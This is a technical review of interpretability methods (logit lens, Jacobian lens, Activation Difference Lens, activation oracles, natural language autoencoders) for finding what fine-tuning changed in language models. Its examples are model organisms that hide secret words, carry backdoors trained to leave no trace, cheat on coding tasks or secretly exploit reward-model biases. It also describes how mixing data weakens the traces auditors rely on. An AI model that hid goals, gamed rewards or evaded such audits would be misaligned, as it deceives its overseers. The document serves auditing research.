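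They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The base model's top prediction for the next token differed from R1-Distill's on 39.2% of tokens. A hybrid with the base model's MLPs and R1-Distill's other weights differed on 28.5%. Adding adapters to the hybrid reduced this to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active latents per token, and to 9.2% with about 10. Fully retraining the hybrid's MLPs gave 8.5%. Dictionaries that reconstruct a complete MLP typically need 20–200 active latents, so in this case the change was much easier to describe than the whole MLP.

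Most of the adapter's latents had no obvious connection to reasoning. Hu and colleagues had a language model classify them based on the texts that most activated each latent and the tokens that latent promoted. About 48% looked like latents from an ordinary language model and responded to things like punctuation or common words. Another 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% seemed related to the habits of reasoning models, such as writing "Wait" or revisiting an assumption.

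A latent that is active on commas shows only that the MLP's output changed at commas. The change could be a slight rotation or rescaling of something the base model already computed, so these shares don't mean that fine-tuning taught the model about punctuation. The labels are also less reliable for weaker activations. In a test where a language model used each label to identify texts that activate the latent, accuracy was 82–84% on the strongest examples but only 69–73% on randomly chosen ones, where chance was 50%.

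Removing each group of latents from the adapter showed that the ordinary-looking ones do matter. The combined model's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 55.2%, with answers of about 7,200 tokens:

| Latents removed | Change in accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |
| Technical content | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| General language | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |

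The reasoning latents affected length far more than the others, but the differences in accuracy were small. Someone who kept only the latents with reasoning-related labels would therefore miss changes that contribute about as much to the model's performance.

Hu and colleagues also studied why R1-Distill so often writes "Wait". They traced one case in which the model hesitated just after finding the correct answer, 70. The prediction depended mainly on latents that promote hesitation words, together with latents active on the formatting tokens of the prompt. They found no adapter latents that checked the answer, and the "70" itself contributed little. Fine-tuning's changes to the MLPs seem to trigger hesitation based on information already in the base model, although the base MLPs may do some checking.

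To test this, they removed all 5,623 latents of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the answers became about half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Adding only these latents to the hybrid restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the answer length. Adding either kind alone had little effect.

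The hybrid already contains R1-Distill's attention weights, however, so this test shows only that the latents are sufficient when combined with whatever fine-tuning changed in attention, which the adapters don't explain. Hu and colleagues also subtracted half of these latents' output in R1-Distill itself. Its answers became shorter, as they had in the hybrid, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

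## What appears when an activation difference is translated into vocabulary tokens?

Researchers have to train a crosscoder or a diff-SAE and label its latents before they can read anything from it. It is quicker to translate a difference into tokens from the model's vocabulary, which are already words or pieces of words. This kind of readout scores every token by how strongly the difference vector promotes it, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring ones. The main tools are the logit lens, Patchscope and the Jacobian lens. Researchers developed all three for states, but the logit lens and the Jacobian lens are nearly linear, so they avoid the failures of an SAE's encoder.

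### The logit lens

After its last layer, a language model normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. This gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to a vector h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

To read a difference, researchers put x′ − x in place of h. Many recent models use a normalisation that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as

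norm(z) = Γz / r(z)

where Γ multiplies each entry by a learned number and r(z) is the root mean square of the entries of z. Since r(z) is the same for all tokens and softmax preserves their order, the ranking depends only on the dot product of each token's row of W_U with Γz. Dot products are linear, so a token's score on x′ − x is its score on x′ minus its score on x. Before normalisation, it makes no difference whether one subtracts first or reads first. The lens has no biases that correct for a missing common component, and no ReLU that turns decreases into zeros.

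The earlier two-dimensional example shows what this achieves. The states were (1, 1) and (0, 1). Suppose that the rows of W_U for "hot", "water" and "cold" equal the directions d1, d2 and d3, and that Γ changes nothing. Without the division by r(z), the scores are:

| Vector | hot | water | cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| State (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Difference (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |

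The SAE represented this difference as d3 alone. The lens also puts "cold" first, but here that is correct, because the score of "cold" rose by 0.8. The drop in "hot" appears at the bottom of the list. Someone who read only the top would still think the change had added something about cold, so both ends are worth reading. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for each direction.

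Normalisation breaks the exact equality. The model divides each state by its root mean square, which is 1 for (1, 1) and about 0.71 for (0, 1). The score of "water" therefore rises from 1 to 1.41, although the difference gives it 0. Normalising a difference also removes its length. A difference a thousandth as long gives practically the same tokens and probabilities, so the listed tokens can have high probabilities even when the change is too small to matter.

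A larger weakness is that the logit lens ignores the layers between h and the output, so it assumes that a middle layer represents concepts along the same directions as the last one. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) applies this kind of readout to steering vectors trained at different depths. Steering worked well in the lower and middle layers, even though the scores there were spread over the vocabulary almost as evenly as for random vectors. It worked worse in the higher layers, where the scores were more concentrated. A meaningless list of tokens therefore doesn't show that a vector has no effect.

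### Patchscope

Patchscope lets the model's own later layers do the translation. The researcher gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with the difference, multiplied by a number λ:

Patchscope(δ) = p(next token | prompt, h_? ← λδ)

If δ represents "cat", the model should continue the pattern with "cat".

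The later layers aren't linear, so decoding the difference can give a different result from decoding each state and comparing the outputs. These layers also receive a vector that lacks the component common to all activations, which is one of the mismatches that made the SAE's results misleading. Whether Patchscope works on differences therefore has to be tested experimentally.

The choice of λ also matters because each later layer normalises its input, which removes the vector's length, but adds its output to a residual stream whose length depends on λ. These outputs can outweigh the difference when λ is small, but they hardly change its direction when λ is very large, so the result should then approach that of the logit lens.

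### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which accounts for the later layers with a single matrix. The Jacobian ∂h_final,s / ∂h_ℓ,t describes how the final vector at token s changes when the vector at layer ℓ and token t changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts, all tokens t and all tokens s from t onwards:

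J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,s / ∂h_ℓ,t]

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves what a direction generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last layers, but the J-lens gives readable results earlier in the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, both lenses produce mostly noise.

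A Jacobian is by definition about differences. If f is the computation from layer ℓ to the output, then for a small δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

The change in the output is therefore approximately J(x)δ, and the unknown f(x) cancels. Applying the lens to a whole state is harder to justify, because it treats the state as a small change from zero, and zero is far from any activation the model normally produces. So the J-lens is mathematically better suited to differences, although Gurnee and colleagues mostly use it to read states.

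The approximation holds only near x, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that this region is smaller where f curves strongly. Some differences are clearly not small. Sharma and Trivedi found that halfway through Llama-2-7B, the difference between base and chat activations is longer than the activation itself.

The lens also uses an average Jacobian in place of the one at x. Yan and colleagues prove that this average is the best linear predictor of the output if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Real activations don't follow one exactly, which adds a second error. In Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with distance from the output, which would help explain why the lens fails in early layers.

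For two models there is a further complication, because fine-tuning changes the later layers and therefore the Jacobian. Marking the fine-tuned model's lens with a prime,

J′x′ − Jx = J(x′ − x) + (J′ − J)x′

Applying the base model's lens to the difference gives only the first term. The resulting token list omits the second term, which describes changes in how later layers use an activation.

The first-order account predicts effects fairly well within its range. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers added the J-lens direction for one word halfway through 19 language models and measured how the log-probabilities of other words changed. The changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the lens's predictions, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. A vector from fine-tuning may have less predictable effects, since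 this test used the lens's own directions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also reports that the effects of contrastive steering vectors are close to a first-order model at small and medium strengths.

Even an accurate lens shows only the part of a difference that corresponds to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues measured the size of this part for concept vectors. To get each vector, they prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", took the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector with 16 J-lens directions, using gradient pursuit with non-negative coefficients. The approximation typically accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance.

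The token-like part, though small, had most of the effect on what the model said. In one test, the model had to choose something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the token-like part of one concept's vector for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so did so in only 5%. A token list can therefore be good evidence of what a difference makes the model say, even though it leaves out most of the difference.

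### Reading the average difference on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* presents the largest test of vocabulary readouts on differences between models, using the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL applies the logit lens and Patchscope to the middle-layer averages described earlier, one for each of the first five token positions across 10,000 general texts. It also uses these averages to steer the fine-tuned model.

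The 33 model organisms came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

Patchscope needed considerable tuning. Words from the repetition prompt often appeared in the results, so the researchers used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high with all of them. They rescaled each difference to the typical length of an activation, then tried 30 further scaling factors, from 0.5 to 200. A language model picked the factor that gave the most coherent set of tokens. This selection favours lists that look meaningful, and when the researchers repeated it with other language models, the choices agreed only moderately. The lists must therefore be compared with those produced from other vectors.

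Another language model, given the training objective, judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to that objective. At the best of the five positions, 20–80% of the Patchscope tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism. The average activations of the original and fine-tuned models gave far fewer relevant tokens, so the information was in the difference between them. The logit lens showed the same pattern more weakly. The list for the cat model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and that for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

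To steer the fine-tuned model, the researchers added each average difference to its activations at every token, as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began with a "cozy cat coffee". Across the organisms, steering made answers to ordinary requests much more similar to the fine-tuning data.

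The best layer for finding relevant tokens can differ from the best layer for steering. In two small models with false facts, the share of relevant tokens increased with depth, peaking at the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* reports a similar difference for trained steering vectors. The researchers also found the signal beyond the first five tokens, even when they looked as far as the 128th, though it was generally weaker later in the text.

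### Can an agent guess the training objective?

To test whether the readouts are useful, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It had to work out what the model had learned, without any hint about the subject, and in some runs it could also question both models. Agents in the comparison group saw only ordinary answers to the 20 prompts but could ask up to 50 questions. A second language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5:

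| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agents with ADL therefore did more than twice as well at finding the broad objective and 30 times as well at finding details. The first ratio is more reliable, because the second divides by 1%, which is less than one model in 33 and presumably counts individual runs. When the weaker GPT-5 Chat replaced GPT-5, the shares with a grade of at least 4 were 60% with ADL and 6% without, a tenfold advantage. The agents without ADL did well on the models with a hidden word, because those models openly played their guessing game.

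The grades also show what kind of information the readouts contain. For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the rough topic, while a grade of 4 requires about a quarter of the implanted facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. For a small Gemma model with false beliefs about baking, the token list included "Culinary" and "masterful", and the agent concluded that the model had learned technical cookery instruction, which earned a grade of 3. Such a list identifies the subject of the training data but doesn't indicate that the instructions are wrong. For the models trained on harmful advice, the agents recognised a problem from the ADL results alone in three of six cases.

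The traces survived even when the difference also included the much larger changes from chat training. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had not been through chat training, instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The agent's grades were about the same with either model subtracted.

### Why narrow training leaves a constant trace

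The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing the topic of cakes. Training never penalizes this shift on unrelated text, so the shift appears there too.

They tested this by undoing the change along one direction. Let P be the projection onto the average difference δ̄, so that Px is the part of x along δ̄. They replaced the fine-tuned activation x′ at every token with

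x̃ = Px + (I − P)x′, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

This takes the component along δ̄ from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. In all three models the researchers tested, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the direction helps the model predict that data. On general text, the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, as it should if the shift is overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, but about as much as it did for control directions made by subtracting activations at random pairs of tokens. They think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that mixing the two models along any direction did damage.

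The experiment supports the explanation but does not fully isolate the constant shift, because replacing Px′ with Px removes every change along δ̄, including any that varies from token to token. Subtracting the fixed vector δ̄ from each activation would be a more specific test.

If uniform data cause the trace, more varied data should reduce it. The researchers retrained three small models on 40,000 documents containing a false fact, mixed with up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of documents and web text, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline.

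Mixing can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false fact. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept most of the false belief while the trace faded, so the readable shift is largely a by-product of the training rather than the belief itself. Models trained on harmful advice stayed misaligned when the researchers mixed in ordinary chats. Their traces weakened, but agents with ADL still did better than agents with 50 questions.

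Two other remedies worked less well. Using fewer training documents reduced the trace, but it also weakened the false belief. Removing the five average differences from the activations during fine-tuning left much of the trace, which suggests that the model can encode the topic along other directions. Full fine-tuning made the trace slightly stronger, so the trace is not an artefact of LoRA, which most of the original organisms used.

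### A shift on every text is not a change in behaviour

In the earlier equation for two models, the average difference on unrelated text contains the change in offset, b′ − b, plus the average changes in use and direction, but little of what depends on the input. A diff-SAE can put the same shift into its decoder's constant, so none of its latents would show it. ADL and a diff-SAE can therefore produce quite different but correct descriptions of the same fine-tuning.

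Averaging activation differences can hide the change that matters most for behaviour, as it did for refusals in Sharma and Trivedi's experiment on Llama-2-7B. A behaviour may also leave no trace in the activation difference on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that training a backdoored model to match its base model whenever the trigger is absent pushes the relevant word far down ADL's list. In the ADL study, ordinary chat training also left little or no readable trace.

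The restriction comes from the averaging, since a lens can be applied to both models at any single token. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a message in which a user said they had taken Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens on the chat model gave "safe" and "safely" when the dose was 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000. On the base model it gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Chat training had evidently taught the model to assess the danger while it was still processing the message.

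Reading a single token this way requires a prompt that brings out the change. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's replies to ordinary coding requests, but not to other requests.

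## Can language models trained to describe activations describe a difference?

A list of tokens such as "stocks" and "investments" suggests a subject, but someone still has to work out what the model learned about it. Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations in whole sentences. The two main kinds of model that do this, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, were trained on single states. Given a difference between two models, they often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, but their descriptions also contain many false claims. Almost all the evidence comes from models with one narrow, known change.

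### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study with LoRA. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, they scale the activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder and add it:

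h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

This norm-matched injection lets the oracle accept vectors of any length, but it discards their length. A tiny difference between two nearly identical models is injected at the same strength as a large one, so the oracle has no information about whether a change is too small to matter.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three tasks:

- **Questions about hidden instructions.** The oracle receives activations from a conversation in which the assistant had been told, for instance, to act like a pirate, and answers questions about the assistant's tone or constraints.
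- **Yes-or-no questions about a text**, adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- **Predicting neighbouring text.** The oracle receives activations from up to 20 tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

The oracles were trained only on activations from the original model, not on differences, but Karvonen and colleagues tried them on differences from six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. These models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Ordinary chats made up half of the fine-tuning data. The researchers reused the test from the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) study, which grades an agent's guess at the fine-tuning objective from 1 to 5. Instead of ADL's token lists and steered answers, the agent received the oracle's answers to one fixed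 question: "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

Both methods averaged a grade of about 2, slightly better than agents that could only question the models. A grade of 2 means the agent found the subject, such as risky finance, while higher grades require noticing that something is wrong with the model. Only one of the six models was misaligned outside its narrow subject, so higher grades may not have been possible for the others. The oracle was easier to use because ADL needs around 100 trial answers to set its steering strength.

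Subtraction may not always be necessary. Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles only the activations of the fine-tuned model. They used models that hint at a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A fair test of reading differences should therefore include descriptions of the fine-tuned model's activations as a baseline.

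### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without any questions and answers to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the model under study together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. The two copies learn to minimise

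‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output and all activations have length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. After training on the summaries alone, an NLA explains about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

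The researchers see it as an advantage that an NLA is not given a question. If someone asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question alone can suggest a plausible answer. If an NLA's description mentions Russian without such a question, that is stronger evidence that the activation contains this information.

### Do analogies show that an NLA can read differences?

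*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs directly on differences. It used the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Their first experiment tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. It used classic analogies from research on word vectors, such as king − man + woman, which should give queen. For each of the 30,176 analogies, they combined the activations of the three given words and sampled four descriptions of the result. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the target word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

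Two controls suggest that the NLA didn't just describe one of the added words and drift to a related one. Descriptions that mentioned neither added word contained the target even more often, in 91–95% of cases. The second control included only analogies where descriptions of the third word alone (here, "woman") never mentioned the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still contained the target 77–82% of the time. Results were less consistent at the chat markers after the word, and at one of these markers the target almost never appeared in any model.

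Blasi Núñez and colleagues take this as support for using NLAs on differences between models, but the step from one to the other is weak. Split each activation again into the shared component m and the rest, u. Then

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman) = m + u(king) − u(man) + u(woman)

h(king) − h(man) = u(king) − u(man)

The coefficients in the first line are 1, −1 and 1, which sum to one, so the analogy vector keeps all of m. The coefficients in a difference sum to zero, so m cancels. An analogy vector, unlike a difference, therefore still resembles an ordinary state in the respect that mattered when SAEs misread steering vectors.

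Suppose every state has squared length 1, m makes up 80% of that, and the u parts are perpendicular to m and to one another. The analogy vector then has squared length 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, and 57% of that comes from m. The difference has squared length 0.4, and none of it comes from m. NLAs rescale every input to a standard length, which doesn't change either share.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues start from the claim that the descriptions of two matching differences, such as king − man and queen − woman, should be similar. They then rearrange this claim into the analogy form. The two forms would be equivalent for a linear tool, but a verbaliser is a language model and far from linear, so the rearranged test leaves the original claim untested.

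Later in the paper, they note that differences lack the shared component and are probably unlike anything in the NLA's training. They respond by training the NLA further rather than restoring the component. A simpler test would be to have the NLA describe m + cδ, where m is the original model's average activation, δ is the difference and c is a scaling factor, and compare the result with its description of m alone. If this worked better than describing δ directly, the missing component would be part of the problem.

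One experiment comes close to this test. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added contrastive steering vectors for 58 concepts to the activations of Qwen3-8B at layer 12, then had an NLA describe the resulting activations. These contain a whole state plus the steering vector, so the shared component is present. The NLA could name injected concepts, and it did so more reliably at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, the layer it had been trained on. This method shows what a steering vector does in a particular context, and the description may also include the context itself.

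### Using one NLA for both models

An NLA for the original model also has to work on activations from its fine-tuned versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had noticed that NLAs transferred well between versions of Claude but hadn't studied this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the transfer by passing activations from fine-tuned models through the NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor.

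For each original model, the table shows the median shift and the average change over 20 Taboo models. The shift is how far fine-tuning moved an activation, as a share of the variance between neutral prompts in the original model. The change is the variance explained on the fine-tuned model minus that on the original, where a variance explained of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

| Original model | Shift, neutral prompts | Change, neutral prompts | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change, secret-word prompts |
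|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

The NLAs mostly transferred to the fine-tuned models. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice and one trained to sound more human also showed no significant loss. The Llama NLA lost much more, but it had started from a higher level and still reconstructed the fine-tuned activations about as well as the Qwen NLA reconstructed those of the original Qwen. However, the original NLA was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code-related text.

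These figures show that an NLA can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's states, but not that its descriptions include what changed. If an NLA were given the fine-tuned model's activations but always reconstructed the original model's perfectly, its error on neutral prompts for Qwen would equal the shift of about 0.09, so it would explain about 91% of the variance. That is better than any of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, yet its descriptions would contain nothing about the fine-tuning.

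Good transfer does make it possible to describe both states instead and compare the texts. This is the equivalent of encode then subtract, and every vector the verbaliser receives would include the shared component. But the verbaliser samples a new description each time, so the two texts would differ in many details even if the states were identical. Someone would have to sample many descriptions of each state and look for claims that are consistently more common for one model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't test this.

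### Secret words and bad advice

In their third experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues had the NLAs describe differences between fine-tuned and original models. For the Taboo models, they used the ADL study's 20 ordinary requests, which had nothing to do with secret words. They sampled four descriptions of the difference at each token and checked whether any contained the secret word.

They recovered the word for most Taboo models. Success rates were highest at the tokens before the user's message, which mark the start of a turn or belong to the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". A language model computes each activation only from the current and earlier tokens, so these activations are the same whatever the user writes. An investigator could therefore find the word without designing a special prompt or having the fine-tuned model generate any text. The best token varied between models,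 so it makes sense to check several. At tokens within the user's message, success rates were mostly below 30%. Gemma 3 12B gave the weakest results.

The NLA mentioned some words regardless of what the model had learned. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in at least one of the four descriptions for about 40% of the differences for models with other secrets. The high success rate for the model whose secret was "book" is therefore weak evidence that the NLA detected the secret. The NLA mentioned most other secret words much more often when they were the model's secret than when they weren't, which is good evidence that its descriptions reflected the difference.

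The same NLAs did less well on broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared four methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give harmful advice. They trained a new activation oracle for this model and used the same 1-to-5 grading as the ADL study. An agent in the comparison group had no interpretability tools but could send the models up to five prompts. Each grade is an average of five runs:

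| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three interpretability methods beat prompting on average, and ADL did best, without any training. The oracle's lead over the NLA came mostly from the financial model. On the other two models, the oracle averaged 2.40 and the NLA 2.54. Three models are too few to tell whether the oracle or the NLA is better.

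Blasi Núñez and colleagues read the NLA's descriptions to see what had gone wrong. Most began with a remark about genre or format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing, if at all. NLAs learn to describe text this way from the summaries used at the start of their training. The agent treated the recurring remarks about genre and format as the important part. Improving the agent's prompt, or adding descriptions from unrelated fine-tuned models to it, might recover some of the lost performance.

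### Training the reader on differences

In the last experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning of two NLAs on a mixture of 30% Taboo differences and 70% analogies. They added a bonus to the usual reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. They trained on six Taboo models, used seven others to choose settings and tested on the remaining seven.

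On the seven test models, the share of descriptions with the correct secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share with another model's secret word mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma 3 12B, the share with the correct word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Gemma NLA had much less to learn from, because its Taboo examples all came from a single token position before the user's message. The activation there is the same for every prompt, so six models gave only six distinct differences.

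The Qwen result shows that training on differences can help, but it doesn't show why. The NLA may have learned to work without the shared component, or it may have learned that a difference usually stands for a single everyday word. All seven test models had the same kind of secret as the training models. A more informative test would use a different kind of change, such as false beliefs or harmful advice.

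Training an activation oracle on a fine-tuned model's own states can make it worse at reading them. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained separate oracles on the original model and on the copies. The effect was clearest for copies trained only to give helpful hints in the game Taboo. An oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy hiding the same word. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside oracles in this last group, so the information reached them but they failed to turn it into an answer. For copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller.

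A plausible explanation is that a concept present in every training activation never helps the oracle tell one answer from another. The oracle can learn to ignore it, along with everything else that all the activations share. But after narrow fine-tuning, a constant shift is often what an investigator wants to find. This is an argument for training the oracle on the original model's activations and then giving it differences, even though they are unfamiliar inputs.

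However, such blind spots don't always develop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA starting from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited known biases in the models that score answers during training. These biases appeared more often in the NLA's descriptions as its training went on, and agents using the NLA could work out the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the model's training data. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer included individual biases but never the scoring models.

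### False and generic descriptions

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions from the four released NLAs into separate claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the text that had produced the activation. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims, depending on the NLA. Yet a language model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options about 97–99% of the time.

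The two results are compatible because a false detail can still indicate the correct theme. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA named a specific chronicle for a passage that discussed Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. They found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

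More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The reward depends only on how well the text helps the reconstructor, which may have learned to use a false detail as a signal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started one NLA off with implausible claims. It ended up explaining almost as much of the variance as a normal NLA (68% versus 70%), but a judge found far fewer of its claims plausible (0.7% versus 7.6%).

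Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. They prefer explanations that researchers can test by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of this kind. In one, they took the description of a rhyme that Claude was planning, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits throughout. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructed activations. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

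*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues in partial defence that a description with many false claims can still help someone choose between several possible accounts, as long as its true claims are the ones that distinguish them. This fits the Taboo experiments, where the rest of a description didn't matter if the secret word appeared more often for the right model.

Checking claims against the text is of little use for descriptions of differences. The secret word was never in the prompt, so a fact-checker would mark a correct description as unsupported. The same problem could undermine attempts to make NLAs more truthful. During the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for true claims about the text and penalized it for false ones. Its accuracy improved substantially, but it became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had injected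 with steering vectors. It may have learned to leave out anything that didn't fit the text, which would include most of what fine-tuning adds.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task instead. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Training then rewards the description for ruling out wrong possibilities, even when it doesn't improve the best single guess. The share of unsupported claims was 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 84% for an NLA that the same researchers trained in the usual way, and 61% compared with 78% for Gemma 3 12B.

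Oracles have similar problems, and their answers are often too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues responded to this kind of criticism in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) with better training data, which made answers more specific. They also gave the oracle the activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, which helped most on tasks that compare two models.

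They argue that some poor results reflect how people score the answers. Their oracles tended to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so on a test for sycophancy the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But given one example with sycophancy and one without, it would assign "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic one 83% of the time. Its probabilities often distinguished the two cases, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was too high.

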